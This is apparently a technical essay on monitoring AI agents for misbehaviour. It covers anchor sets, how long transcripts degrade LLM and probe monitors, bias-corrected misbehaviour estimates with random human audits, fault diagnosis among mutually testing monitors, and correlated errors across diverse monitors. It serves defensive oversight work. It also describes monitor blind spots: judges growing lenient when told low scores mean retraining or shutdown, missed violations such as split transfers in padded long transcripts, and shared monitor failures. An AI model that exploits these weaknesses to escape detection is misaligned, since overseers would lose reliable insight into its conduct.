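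A monitor can treat anchors differently without recognising them if their instructions differ from those for live items. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three judges the same 1,520 responses and varied one sentence in the instructions. When told that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained or shut down, the judges became more lenient. In the worst case, detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, or about 30%. If such a sentence appeared only in the live instructions, the anchors would not reveal its effect. The operator should therefore send anchors through the same software, with the same instructions, as live items.

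Leaked anchors are a particular risk with public datasets like the two Li used, because a new judge may have trained on them. The judge could then reproduce memorized human ratings on the anchors while applying a different standard to live responses. A leak would therefore make the absence of an alarm much weaker evidence that the judge had not changed, though an alarm would still be good evidence that it had. Private anchors reduce this risk. If a language model labels the anchors, its labels may share the monitor's errors.

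Stale anchors tend to cause the opposite problem. Suppose a company decides that its coding agent may delete old branches after all and updates the monitor's prompt. The monitor rightly stops flagging these deletions, but the anchors still have them labelled as misbehaviour, so the anchor alarm goes off. The alarm correctly signals a change in the monitor, but it is the labels that need correcting. The live work can also become less like the anchors while the monitor stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) calls the resulting loss of agreement with people "judge drift", the same term Li uses for a change in the judge itself.

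### What fresh labels cost

Netflix has people label new items every week to check the LLM judges that review its recommendation blurbs, the one or two sentences that explain why a viewer might like a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 blurbs, each rated by at least three people, which makes at least 900 ratings. If each rating takes a minute, that is 15 hours of work a week. If the items were coding transcripts and each person took 20 minutes to read one, the work would take 300 hours a week, or seven to eight full-time staff.

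A judge passes if its agreement with the majority is no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's, so the threshold is lower in hard weeks, when the raters disagree more. The judges passed every week of a five-week trial, so Netflix has not yet had to use its procedure for correcting a judge on the live service. The weekly reading still helped raters notice problems that the agreement figures could easily have missed, such as poor comparisons between stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultures.

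Fresh samples reflect current work, but if agreement falls, either the judge or the items may have changed, whereas the items in a frozen set stay the same. A frozen set of 200 items with three raters per item needs 600 ratings at the start. Replacing a tenth of the items each year, as the airport did with its images, adds only 60 ratings a year.

Each replacement needs a new baseline, though, which has to come from the current monitor. If that monitor has already changed unnoticed, the change will become part of the new baseline. It is safer to check the old anchors first, replace a few at a time and keep some of the originals as long as their labels are still correct.

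## Can a monitor become unreliable without changing?

A monitor's error rates depend on what it reads as well as on how it works. Suppose a company replaces its coding agent with one that works in longer sessions. The monitor keeps the same model, prompt and threshold, but it may make more mistakes on the longer transcripts. The anchors come from the old agent's sessions, so their scores stay the same. Under Li's rule, an alarm counts against the monitored system if the anchor scores hold steady, so the operator would blame the new agent even if the monitor's mistakes caused the alarm.

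### Longer transcripts

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 records of AI agents using websites and compared the experts' verdicts with those of language-model judges. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites a later analysis that divided the records into thirds by length. The table gives the share of successful runs that each judge recognised as successful.

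| Judge | Shortest third | Longest third |
|---|---:|---:|
| AER (an older design, running on GPT-4o) | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

These judges assessed whether runs succeeded, not whether the system misbehaved. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever AER reported a failure would raise false alarms on 16% of the short successful runs and 82% of the long ones. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they don't claim that length alone causes the drop. Long runs may also involve harder tasks. The experts did mark unnecessary actions that could have side effects, which are closer to misbehaviour. When GPT-4o mini reported such an action, it was right only about 7% of the time. The figures by length don't cover those reports.

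Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how transcript length affects the detection of misbehaviour in *Paranoid Monitors*. They started with transcripts of an agent that reads a user's email and pays her friends what she owes them, then added email and file searches to stretch some transcripts beyond 50,000 tokens. Each transcript with a violation had a benign twin without it. In one kind of violation, the agent paid a misspelled address, and in another it split a forbidden $9,500 transfer into three smaller payments. Seven Claude models acted as monitors and rated the transcripts from 1 to 5 for suspicion. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes rated the benign twins as more suspicious than the bad transcripts. Beyond 50,000, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the two almost the same average rating.

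The extra searches also changed the mix of tools in most transcripts, so length may not be the only cause. But the mix barely changed for the split transfers, and Sonnet 4.5's gap still narrowed sharply. Yang and colleagues restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation by having one model list the relevant facts and another judge only the list. The first model needs separate instructions for each kind of violation, so this method may not help with a kind that nobody anticipated.

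Length does not affect every monitor in the same way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that look for requests for help with cyberattacks, which is misuse by the user rather than misbehaviour by the model. Some were language models, and others were probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations.

| Monitor | Misses, short prompts | Misses, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
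|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole text, so a short harmful passage in a long prompt can have too little effect on the average to be detected. The MultiMax probe relies on the highest-scoring tokens, and a longer text presumably has more harmless tokens that could score highly. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute.

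Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found a similar split among seven language models. The models compared two runs of a session and judged whether one customer's data had leaked to another. As the sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five stayed level or improved. Their results on short sessions did not predict which models would lose accuracy. The sessions were artificial and the models are now old, but an operator would be unwise to assume that a monitor that is accurate on short sessions will be as accurate on long ones.

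Other features of a text can also affect how often a monitor raises false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. With its threshold set to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless prompts, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which of four models it was reading.

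### A correction that doubles the answer

There is a standard way to allow for a monitor's errors when estimating how often a model misbehaves. If a monitor has sensitivity s and specificity t, and a share θ of transcripts contain misbehaviour, the share it flags is

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. The formula works even if misbehaviour is much more common in live traffic than in the labelled transcripts the operator used to measure s and t, but it assumes that s and t are the same in both.

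Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of transcripts contain misbehaviour and the operator has measured the monitor's sensitivity as 0.90 and its specificity as 0.98. The monitor flags 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4% of transcripts, and the formula correctly returns 5%.

Now a new model arrives that misbehaves just as often but works in longer sessions. The monitor's specificity has always been 0.99 on short transcripts and 0.89 on long ones. Long transcripts made up 10% of the acceptable ones in the labelled set, which gives the measured average of 0.98. They make up 60% of the new model's acceptable transcripts, so the average falls to 0.93. The monitor now flags

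0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.07 = 0.1115,

or about 11.2%. The formula, still using 0.98, gives

(0.1115 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.104.

The operator would conclude that the new model misbehaves in 10.4% of transcripts, although the true rate is still 5%. If the old model had misbehaved in 7%, the operator might withdraw the better model in favour of the worse one. Each alarm is also weaker evidence of misbehaviour, because only about 40% of alarms are correct after the change, down from about 70% before it.

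### The size of the bias

Ameur and colleagues derive the exact error that results from measuring error rates on one set of transcripts and applying them to another. Their theorem concerns success rates, but the algebra is the same for misbehaviour rates.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The model whose misbehaviour rate the operator wants to know |
| θₐ | That model's true misbehaviour rate |
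| x | The features of a transcript, such as its length, type of task and number of tool calls |
| s(x), t(x) | The monitor's sensitivity and specificity on transcripts with features x |
| s₀, t₀ | The averages in the labelled set: s(x) over its misbehaving transcripts and t(x) over its acceptable ones |
| sₐ*, tₐ* | The same two averages for model a's transcripts |
| J₀ | s₀ + t₀ − 1, which must not be zero |
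| Bₐ | The bias in the corrected estimate |

With enough labelled and live transcripts, the corrected estimate settles at θₐ + Bₐ, where

Bₐ = [θₐ(sₐ* − s₀) + (1 − θₐ)(t₀ − tₐ*)] / J₀

The proof starts from the share of the model's transcripts that the monitor flags, which is θₐsₐ* + (1 − θₐ)(1 − tₐ*). Substituting this share into the standard correction and subtracting θₐ gives Bₐ. In the example, sensitivity hasn't changed, so the bias is 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.88 = 0.054, which is the gap between 5% and 10.4%.

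When misbehaviour is rare, a change in specificity matters far more than an equal change in sensitivity, because specificity has a weight of 1 − θₐ. A large loss of sensitivity can still make the estimated rate of misbehaviour too low. If the monitor's sensitivity halved to 0.45 on the new model's transcripts and its specificity stayed at 0.98, the correction would give a rate of 2.4%, about half the true rate.

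The theorem assumes that the monitor's chance of flagging a transcript depends only on the transcript's features and whether it is acceptable or misbehaving, not on which model produced it. A monitor that was lenient towards its own model family's style could break this assumption. The formula would still hold if sₐ* and tₐ* were defined as the monitor's actual rates on model a, but the operator could no longer attribute the bias to length or another listed feature.

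Asking the same monitor several times and taking the majority verdict may make the bias worse. If a judge has a 36% chance of recognising that a long run succeeded, taking the majority of three independent verdicts lowers that chance to 30%.

### Correcting for each kind of transcript

An operator who knew how length affected the monitor could use 0.93 in the formula instead of 0.98 and get 5% again. But this requires enough labels for every kind of transcript the new model produces. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds, differing in length, task type and number of tool calls, and required at least five labels of each outcome for each. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new transcripts on average belonged to kinds that met this requirement, and the estimated success rate was off by about 19 percentage points. With 4,800 labels, about 80% did, and the estimate was still off by nearly 8 points.

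Where labels are missing, the operator can report a range for the success rate. In one example, 20% of transcripts were long and too few of those had labels, so the data were consistent with any success rate from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the monitor's error rates on short transcripts to the long ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is outside the range.

### Auditing a random sample

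A random human audit measures the new model's transcripts directly. Every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of being selected, and people label the selected ones. Suppose the new model has produced 10,000 transcripts, and people read a random 20% of the flagged ones and 10% of the rest. On average, they would find the following.

| | Total | Read | Misbehaviour found | Each one stands for | Estimated misbehaviour |
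|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,115 | 223 | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Not flagged | 8,885 | 889 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The estimate is 500 in 10,000, or 5%. It would vary with the transcripts selected, but about 95% of such audits would give a figure between 4.1% and 5.9%, well below 10.4%. The audit also shows what went wrong, because 133 of the 223 flagged transcripts turn out to be acceptable. That implies about 665 false alarms among 9,500 acceptable transcripts, or a specificity of 93%. The estimate of sensitivity is much less certain because it depends on the five misses people happened to find.

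Reading only the flagged transcripts would not be enough, because the 50 misses are among the unflagged ones. User complaints can't replace the random sample either, because nobody knows how likely a given incident is to produce a complaint.

Ameur and colleagues use a refinement called augmented inverse-probability weighting:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [ m(Vᵢ) + (Rᵢ / φ(Vᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − m(Vᵢ)) ]

Here θ̂ is the estimated misbehaviour rate, and the sum runs over all n transcripts. Vᵢ contains the features of transcript i and the monitor's verdict on it. m(Vᵢ) is the predicted probability, given Vᵢ, that the transcript contains misbehaviour, and φ(Vᵢ) is the probability that it is selected for people to read. Rᵢ is 1 if people read the transcript and 0 if they don't, and Yᵢ is their label, 1 for misbehaviour and 0 for acceptable conduct.

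The formula starts with the predictions and uses the audit to correct them. If old data suggest that 70% of flagged transcripts contain misbehaviour and the audit finds 40%, the second term removes the extra 30 percentage points. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the prediction for a transcript doesn't use that transcript's own label.

The operator can also base the selection chances on the predictions. The most efficient rule makes φ proportional to √(m(1 − m)), subject to a minimum, so that people read more of the transcripts whose labels are hard to predict. In the example, people would then read 45% of the flagged transcripts and 7% of the others, which is about the same amount of reading as before, and the range would narrow to 4.4%–5.6%.

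In 250 simulated evaluations of four agents, the standard correction was off by an average of 24.5 percentage points for the worst-affected agent, even though it used the exact average error rates for the calibration data. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly. With random audits, the bias stayed below 0.3 points for every agent. The intervals contained the true value 93.9% of the time when every run was equally likely to be audited, and 95.0% when the chance of an audit depended on uncertainty. But the benchmark is semi-synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues say that tests on real agents with live judges are needed. The results are good evidence that the audit works when its assumptions hold, but much weaker evidence of how large the bias is in practice.

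The assumption most likely to be false is that the human labels are correct. If people made errors as often as the auditors of the sabotaged research assignments did, they would report misbehaviour in about 36% of the new model's transcripts, which is a less accurate estimate than the uncorrected flag rate. That sabotage was unusually hard to spot, but auditing long agent sessions might not be much easier.

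Operators who check the results as they come in need an e-process here too. In simulations with a check after every run, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in 53.5% of cases. Intervals based on an e-process did so in 99.5% of cases, but they were wider. The e-process's coverage guarantee requires the model and the mix of tasks to stay the same throughout the audit.

### Fault, change or mismatch?

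Control engineers count a deviation as a fault only if it is not permitted, so whether a monitor is faulty depends on what it is supposed to do. In the example, the monitor responds to any transcript exactly as it did before, but its specificity on live work has fallen from 98% to 93%. If the operator requires 98% on whatever the company's agents produce, the monitor has a fault. If its makers promised 98% only for transcripts like the labelled ones, it is working as specified, and the operator is using it on transcripts that the promise doesn't cover.

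It is also partly right to call the case a model change, because the new model caused the extra alarms and bringing back the old one would stop them. But the new model doesn't misbehave any more often than the old one, so the company would be giving it up because its transcripts are long.

Treating a mismatch between the model and the monitor as a third diagnosis is more useful, because it calls for a different repair. Neither reinstalling the monitor nor training the model to behave better would help. The operator could set a separate threshold for long transcripts, train the monitor on them, or have it judge a shorter list of facts. The operator can tell the three diagnoses apart by using an audit together with the old anchors.

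| Diagnosis | Scores on the old anchors | Misbehaviour rate in the audit | Monitor's error rates in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves more | Unchanged | Higher | Unchanged |
| The monitor has changed | Changed | Unchanged | Changed |
| Mismatch | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed |

Real cases may combine them. A new model could both misbehave more and write transcripts that are harder for the monitor to read. The audit would then show a change in both of the last two columns.

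A second monitor may give an earlier hint. Suppose it has the same calibrated error rates as the first, makes its errors independently and stays accurate on long transcripts. The two would disagree on about 4.6% of the old model's transcripts and 9.2% of the new one's. If misbehaviour had risen to 10.4% and both monitors were working normally, they would disagree on only about 5.4% of the new model's transcripts. The swap test would show the same mismatch as an interaction. If both monitors misjudged the same long transcripts, they would still agree, and neither comparison would reveal the problem.

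## When monitors test one another, how many faults can be located?

Human audits are slow, so an operator may want the monitors to check one another. One monitor could read another's verdicts, or give it test transcripts, and report whether it seems to be working. But a faulty monitor's reports on the others are unreliable too. Computer engineers studied the same problem in the 1960s, when they expected computers to consist of parts that could test each other.

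### The 1967 model

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, divide a computer into units, each of which is either healthy or faulty. Their model appeared in a journal in 1967 and is now called the PMC model, after their initials. Each unit tests some of the others and reports 0 if the unit it tests seems healthy and 1 if it seems faulty. The model assumes that a healthy unit's reports are always right, while a faulty unit's reports may be right or wrong. Someone outside the system uses the full set of reports, called the syndrome, to work out which units are faulty.

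Computer scientists would now call such faults Byzantine, as Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) note in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*. The faulty units need not be malicious, but the model allows for the worst combination of reports they could produce.

Zhu (2017) points out in *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* that every syndrome is consistent with all the units being faulty. Engineers therefore assume a maximum number of faults, t. A system is t-diagnosable if the syndrome shows exactly which units are faulty whenever there are no more than t of them.

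The standard example is a ring of five units, in which unit 1 tests unit 2, unit 2 tests unit 3, and so on until unit 5 tests unit 1. In the table, x means the report could be either 0 or 1.

| Faulty units | 1 on 2 | 2 on 3 | 3 on 4 | 4 on 5 | 5 on 1 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | x | x | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | x | 1 | x | 0 | 1 |

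If only one unit is faulty, the syndrome contains three 0s in a row followed by a 1, and that 1 identifies the faulty unit. The ring is therefore 1-diagnosable. It isn't 2-diagnosable, because if units 1 and 2 are both faulty and unit 2 reports 0 on unit 3, a fault in unit 1 alone could produce the same syndrome.

Unit 1 is faulty in both cases, though. Preparata and colleagues show that when one or two units in this ring are faulty, the syndrome always identifies at least one of them. An engineer can replace that unit and run the tests again to find any remaining fault. This approach is called sequential diagnosis. For 14 units with up to six faults, one of their sequential designs needs 24 tests, while locating all the faults at once takes at least 84.

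### Three conditions for locating every fault

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, give the general rule. A system of n units is t-diagnosable if and only if it meets three conditions:

- n is at least 2t + 1.
- At least t other units test each unit.
- For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p units tests, between them, more than p units outside the group.

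The first condition is necessary because 2t units could split into two groups of t, with the members of each group reporting that their own group is healthy and the other is faulty. Either group could be the faulty one, and the syndrome would be the same in both cases.

The second condition is necessary because if a unit has fewer than t testers, all of them might be faulty. Their reports would then carry no information about the unit, which could also be faulty without bringing the number of faulty units above t.

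These first two conditions come from the original paper. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that they are sufficient if no two units test each other, and also solved the general case. The two conditions are not always sufficient when units do test each other. For example, four units could be split into two pairs, with each unit testing only its partner. This meets both conditions for locating one fault, because there are enough units and each has a tester. But if the members of one pair report each other as faulty, either could be the faulty one, and neither member of the other pair tests them.

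Hurwicz's circle of three guards, in which each watches the next, meets all three conditions for one fault. So it can locate one bad guard, as long as the good guards never make a mistake.

### A model that tests nobody

AI monitors can test the monitored model and one another, but the model doesn't test the monitors. Suppose there are two monitors, A and B, and at most one of the three systems is faulty, where a misbehaving model counts as faulty.

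| What is wrong | A on the model | B on the model | A on B | B on A |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor A | x | 0 | x | 1 |
| Monitor B | 0 | x | 1 | x |

The operator can always tell whether the fault is in the model or in a monitor, because only a misbehaving model makes both monitors report 1 on it. But if both monitors report 0 on the model and 1 on each other, the syndrome is 0011, which fits a fault in A and a fault in B equally well. Every other syndrome in the last two rows identifies the faulty monitor. The third condition fails here because the model, taken as a group of one, tests nothing. With a third monitor, the operator can locate any single fault.

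The table depends on the assumption that there is only one fault. If only B flags the model, the table lists B as faulty, because a working A would also have flagged real misbehaviour. In Setia and colleagues' comparison of a transcript judge with a judge that inspected records, only one of the two caught the harm in 43 of 127 harmful cases. An operator who applied this table to their verdicts would have cleared the agent in all 43 cases and blamed the judge that caught the harm.

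If there can be two faults, even three monitors aren't enough to tell whether the model is misbehaving. Suppose A and B flag the model and report that each other is working and C is faulty, while C clears the model and reports that A and B are faulty. Either A and B are faulty and happen to agree, or the model is misbehaving and C is faulty. Both explanations involve two faults, counting the model's misbehavior as one, so choosing the explanation with fewer faults doesn't help.

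More generally, suppose that up to t monitors may be faulty. With 2t monitors, t could flag the model and the other t could clear it, with each group reporting that its own members are healthy, and the operator couldn't tell which group was right. With 2t + 1 monitors, at least t + 1 are healthy, so the majority verdict on the model is right. The operator can reach that verdict without the monitors' reports on each other, but those reports help to locate a faulty monitor that happens to be right about the model.

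| Faults that may occur | Monitors needed to settle the model's state | Monitors needed to locate every fault |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| One in all | 2 | 3 |
| Two in all | 4 | 5 |
| t in all | 2t | 2t + 1 |
| t monitors, and possibly the model too | 2t + 1 | 2t + 1 |

The operator has to carefully choose t, the largest number of monitors that could be faulty at the same time. If two monitors run on the same language model, one bad update can break both, so t is at least 2. If the monitored model may also be misbehaving, the operator needs at least five monitors to determine whether it is.

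### Cross-checks in a self-driving car

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2023) applies this theory to the part of a self-driving car's software that detects obstacles. The experiments used Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, in a simulator. Three of Apollo's modules detect obstacles, each using a different sensor (a camera, a radar or a laser scanner called a lidar), and a fourth combines their results. Each module's output can be wrong in three ways: it can miss or invent an obstacle, place one more than 2.5 metres from its true position, or misidentify one.

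Eighteen tests compared the modules' outputs, three for each of the six pairs of modules. The modules didn't test each other directly. For example, one test failed if two modules reported different numbers of obstacles in the area both covered. A failed test shows that at least one of the two outputs is probably wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

The researchers ran ten difficult scenarios in a simulator, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. They collected 1,650 snapshots and took the correct answers from the simulator. They used 1,320 snapshots for training and 165 for the final test. They compared several ways of diagnosing faults from the test results.

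The probabilistic method learned from the training snapshots how faults relate to test results, then chose the most likely combination of faults. Another method chose the smallest set of faults that could explain the failed tests. Of the two simplest methods, one marked both outputs in a failed test as faulty, and the other marked only the output from the module that ranked lower in a fixed order of trust.

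| Method | Locating faults in outputs | Locating faults in modules | Detecting that there is a fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most likely faults | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Fewest faults | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less trusted module | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Blame both | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic method was best at locating faults in outputs but worst at detecting faults, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. The fixed ranking was better at locating faults in modules, even though it wasn't learned from the data. This gives AI operators a reason to record which monitor has been more reliable before a dispute arises.

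The percentages overstate how well the methods locate faults, because they also count the many absent faults that a method correctly left out. The probabilistic method found only about 67% of the faults that were present, although 85% of those it reported were real. The researchers also split the snapshots into training and test sets at random, so some test snapshots came from 0.3 seconds before or after a training snapshot. Faults would probably be harder to locate in a completely new scenario.

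The guarantee depends on what a passed test means. If a test always fails when either output is wrong, the system can locate any five faults. If a test may pass when both outputs are wrong, the number falls to three. If it may pass whenever anything is wrong, there is no guarantee. The fewest-faults method used this last assumption, so it had no guarantee, but it still worked well on average, at 93.7%.

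An extra scenario, in which a deer crossed the road, shows how such a test can pass when it shouldn't. The radar detected the deer but the camera didn't, and this disagreement set off an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But the deer then left the radar's field of view. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped for a while.

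### When healthy monitors make mistakes

In the 1967 model, a healthy tester is always right. No AI monitor meets that standard.

Suppose three healthy monitors each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, their errors are independent, and 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour. The monitors will disagree about whether the model misbehaved on roughly 6% of transcripts. Under the 1967 rules, each disagreement proves that at least one monitor is faulty, so an operator who followed those rules would report about 600 monitor faults in 10,000 transcripts even though all three monitors were healthy.

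If one of the three monitors breaks and flags half of all transcripts at random, the majority verdict misses 10% of misbehaviour and flags 2% of acceptable transcripts, the same error rates as one healthy monitor working alone. This is because the two healthy monitors decide the verdict when they agree, and the broken one decides it at random when they disagree. The extra monitors offset the fault, but the majority verdict on the model is still sometimes wrong, whereas the theory says it should always be right.

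Zhu studied a related problem in networks of processors, where a bad connection can make a healthy tester report a fault that doesn't exist. In one type of network, 16 processors are each tested by four neighbours, and the combined test results can locate up to four faulty processors. That number falls by one for each bad connection engineers have to allow for. Healthy monitors' mistakes similarly reduce the number of faulty monitors a majority vote can tolerate. If up to t monitors may be faulty and up to e healthy ones may be wrong about the same transcript, the vote needs 2(t + e) + 1 monitors to guarantee the right verdict. Allowing for one faulty monitor requires three monitors in total, and allowing for one mistaken healthy monitor as well requires five.

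Testing a monitor on many transcripts makes the old assumption more realistic, because occasional errors average out. The operator can then be fairly confident about large faults in the monitors. But this doesn't help much with a single suspicious action by the model, because there may be only one transcript to judge.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested how well language models could name and locate faults that researchers had planted in AI agent systems. The models' accuracy was low, though a matching reference run helped with some types of fault. A monitor that spots misbehaviour well could still be a poor tester of other monitors.

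How testers share their findings also affects how accurately they locate faults. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had the agents in a failed system vote on which component was to blame. When each agent first assessed the session alone and then voted privately, the group beat a single language-model evaluator in all nine comparisons, by up to 50 percentage points. When the agents read each other's assessments before voting, they tended to settle on the same component, often the wrong one. Letting them question each other didn't recover the lost accuracy. These agents were explaining failures in their own teams, not checking monitors for misbehaviour, but the result is a good reason to collect each monitor's report before showing it the others.

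### What probabilities change

Probabilistic versions of the theory do not require a diagnosis to be right in every possible case. *Diagnosabilities of regular networks* describes an early version by Maheshwari and Hakimi, in which the test results must identify every sufficiently likely set of faults, whatever its size. With another method, the chance of a correct diagnosis could approach 100% if the number of tests grew slightly faster than the number of units.

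Antonante and colleagues instead limit the average number of mistakes in a diagnosis, counting both missed faults and false accusations. If a method has been tried on m labelled cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true average ≤ observed average + N × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m),

where N is the number of possible faults. For one model and three monitors, N is 4. If a method averaged 0.3 mistakes in 1,000 labelled cases, the operator could be 95% confident that its true average was below about 0.47. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases. The bound also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones.

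Probabilities can also help when two explanations fit the same syndrome. In the earlier dispute, A and B flag the model and report C as faulty, while C clears the model and reports A and B as faulty. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of cases, each monitor has a 3% chance of being faulty, a faulty monitor reports at random, and healthy monitors make no mistakes.

If the monitors fail independently, the probability that the model is misbehaving is about 72%. Two faulty monitors would have to produce six matching reports by chance, whereas a faulty C would have to produce only three. But if A and B always break together and then give the same answers, the probability falls to about 1%. The reports are identical in both cases, so the operator needs to know how likely A and B are to fail together.

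## Does using different AI models as monitors prevent shared errors?

To reduce the chance that two monitors fail together, an operator can build them on models from different companies. Engineers call this diverse redundancy. Separate designers use different designs for parts that do the same job, in the hope that no single mistake affects them all. The approach has a mixed record in engineering, and using language models from different companies seems to reduce shared errors only a little.

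### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the output that the majority of versions produce is treated as correct. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

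Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version ran on the same million random test cases. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight versions failed.

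Versions from different universities also failed on the same cases. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from California, failed on every one of those cases. Less than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Knight and Leveson don't think the specification caused this mistake. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

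The experiment used one small program, written mostly by students with little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson called those attacks inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Pairing two versions can help even when their failures are strongly correlated. Version 20 failed 936 times, while versions 3 and 20 failed together 325 times. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the software researcher Les Hatton later found useful gains even when versions didn't fail independently.

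### Two frozen sensors

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. Three sensors measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If that angle is too large, the wings stall, so the flight computers lower the nose when the measured angle passes a limit.

Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU (2015), report that sensors 1 and 2 froze about eight minutes after take-off and that their readings stayed near 4.5 degrees for the next hour and a half. The limit falls as the aircraft flies faster, and it had fallen to 4.2 degrees when the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. It lost about 4,000 feet before the commander levelled off by pulling back on the stick, and he had to keep pulling to hold the altitude.

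Roughly speaking, two bad sensors outvoted a good one. The computers compare each reading with the average of all three and reject a sensor that is too far off. As long as sensors 1 and 2 pass, the computers use only those two for control. Sensor 3 was working, but about a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected it for disagreeing with the others. A check designed to remove bad sensors had removed the only good one, though this didn't cause the dive.

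The crew also switched off the unit that processed sensor 3, which changed nothing. Technicians on the ground then looked at the readings and suggested that the other two sensors had frozen. When the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, the nose-lowering protection stopped, and they landed safely.

All three sensors were the same model, so the aircraft had redundancy without diversity of design. In an earlier accident near Perpignan, an A320 also had two frozen sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had got into both when someone rinsed the aircraft three days before. Like the two badly calibrated flow meters on the pump, sensors that freeze together can make a working machine look faulty.

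### From error rates to shared errors

How often two monitors make the same error depends on their error rates and on the correlation between their errors. The correlation, ρ, is zero if an error by one monitor gives no information about the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

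Here p₁ and p₂ are the two monitors' error rates. Suppose one monitor misses 10% of misbehaviour and the other misses 5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both monitors miss 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.0654, or about 2.5%, of misbehaviour.

| Correlation | Misbehaviour both monitors miss | Share of the better monitor's misses that the other catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
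| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5.0% | 0% |

An operator who assumed the two monitors' errors were independent would expect one case in 200 to get past both, but the true figure could be one in 40.

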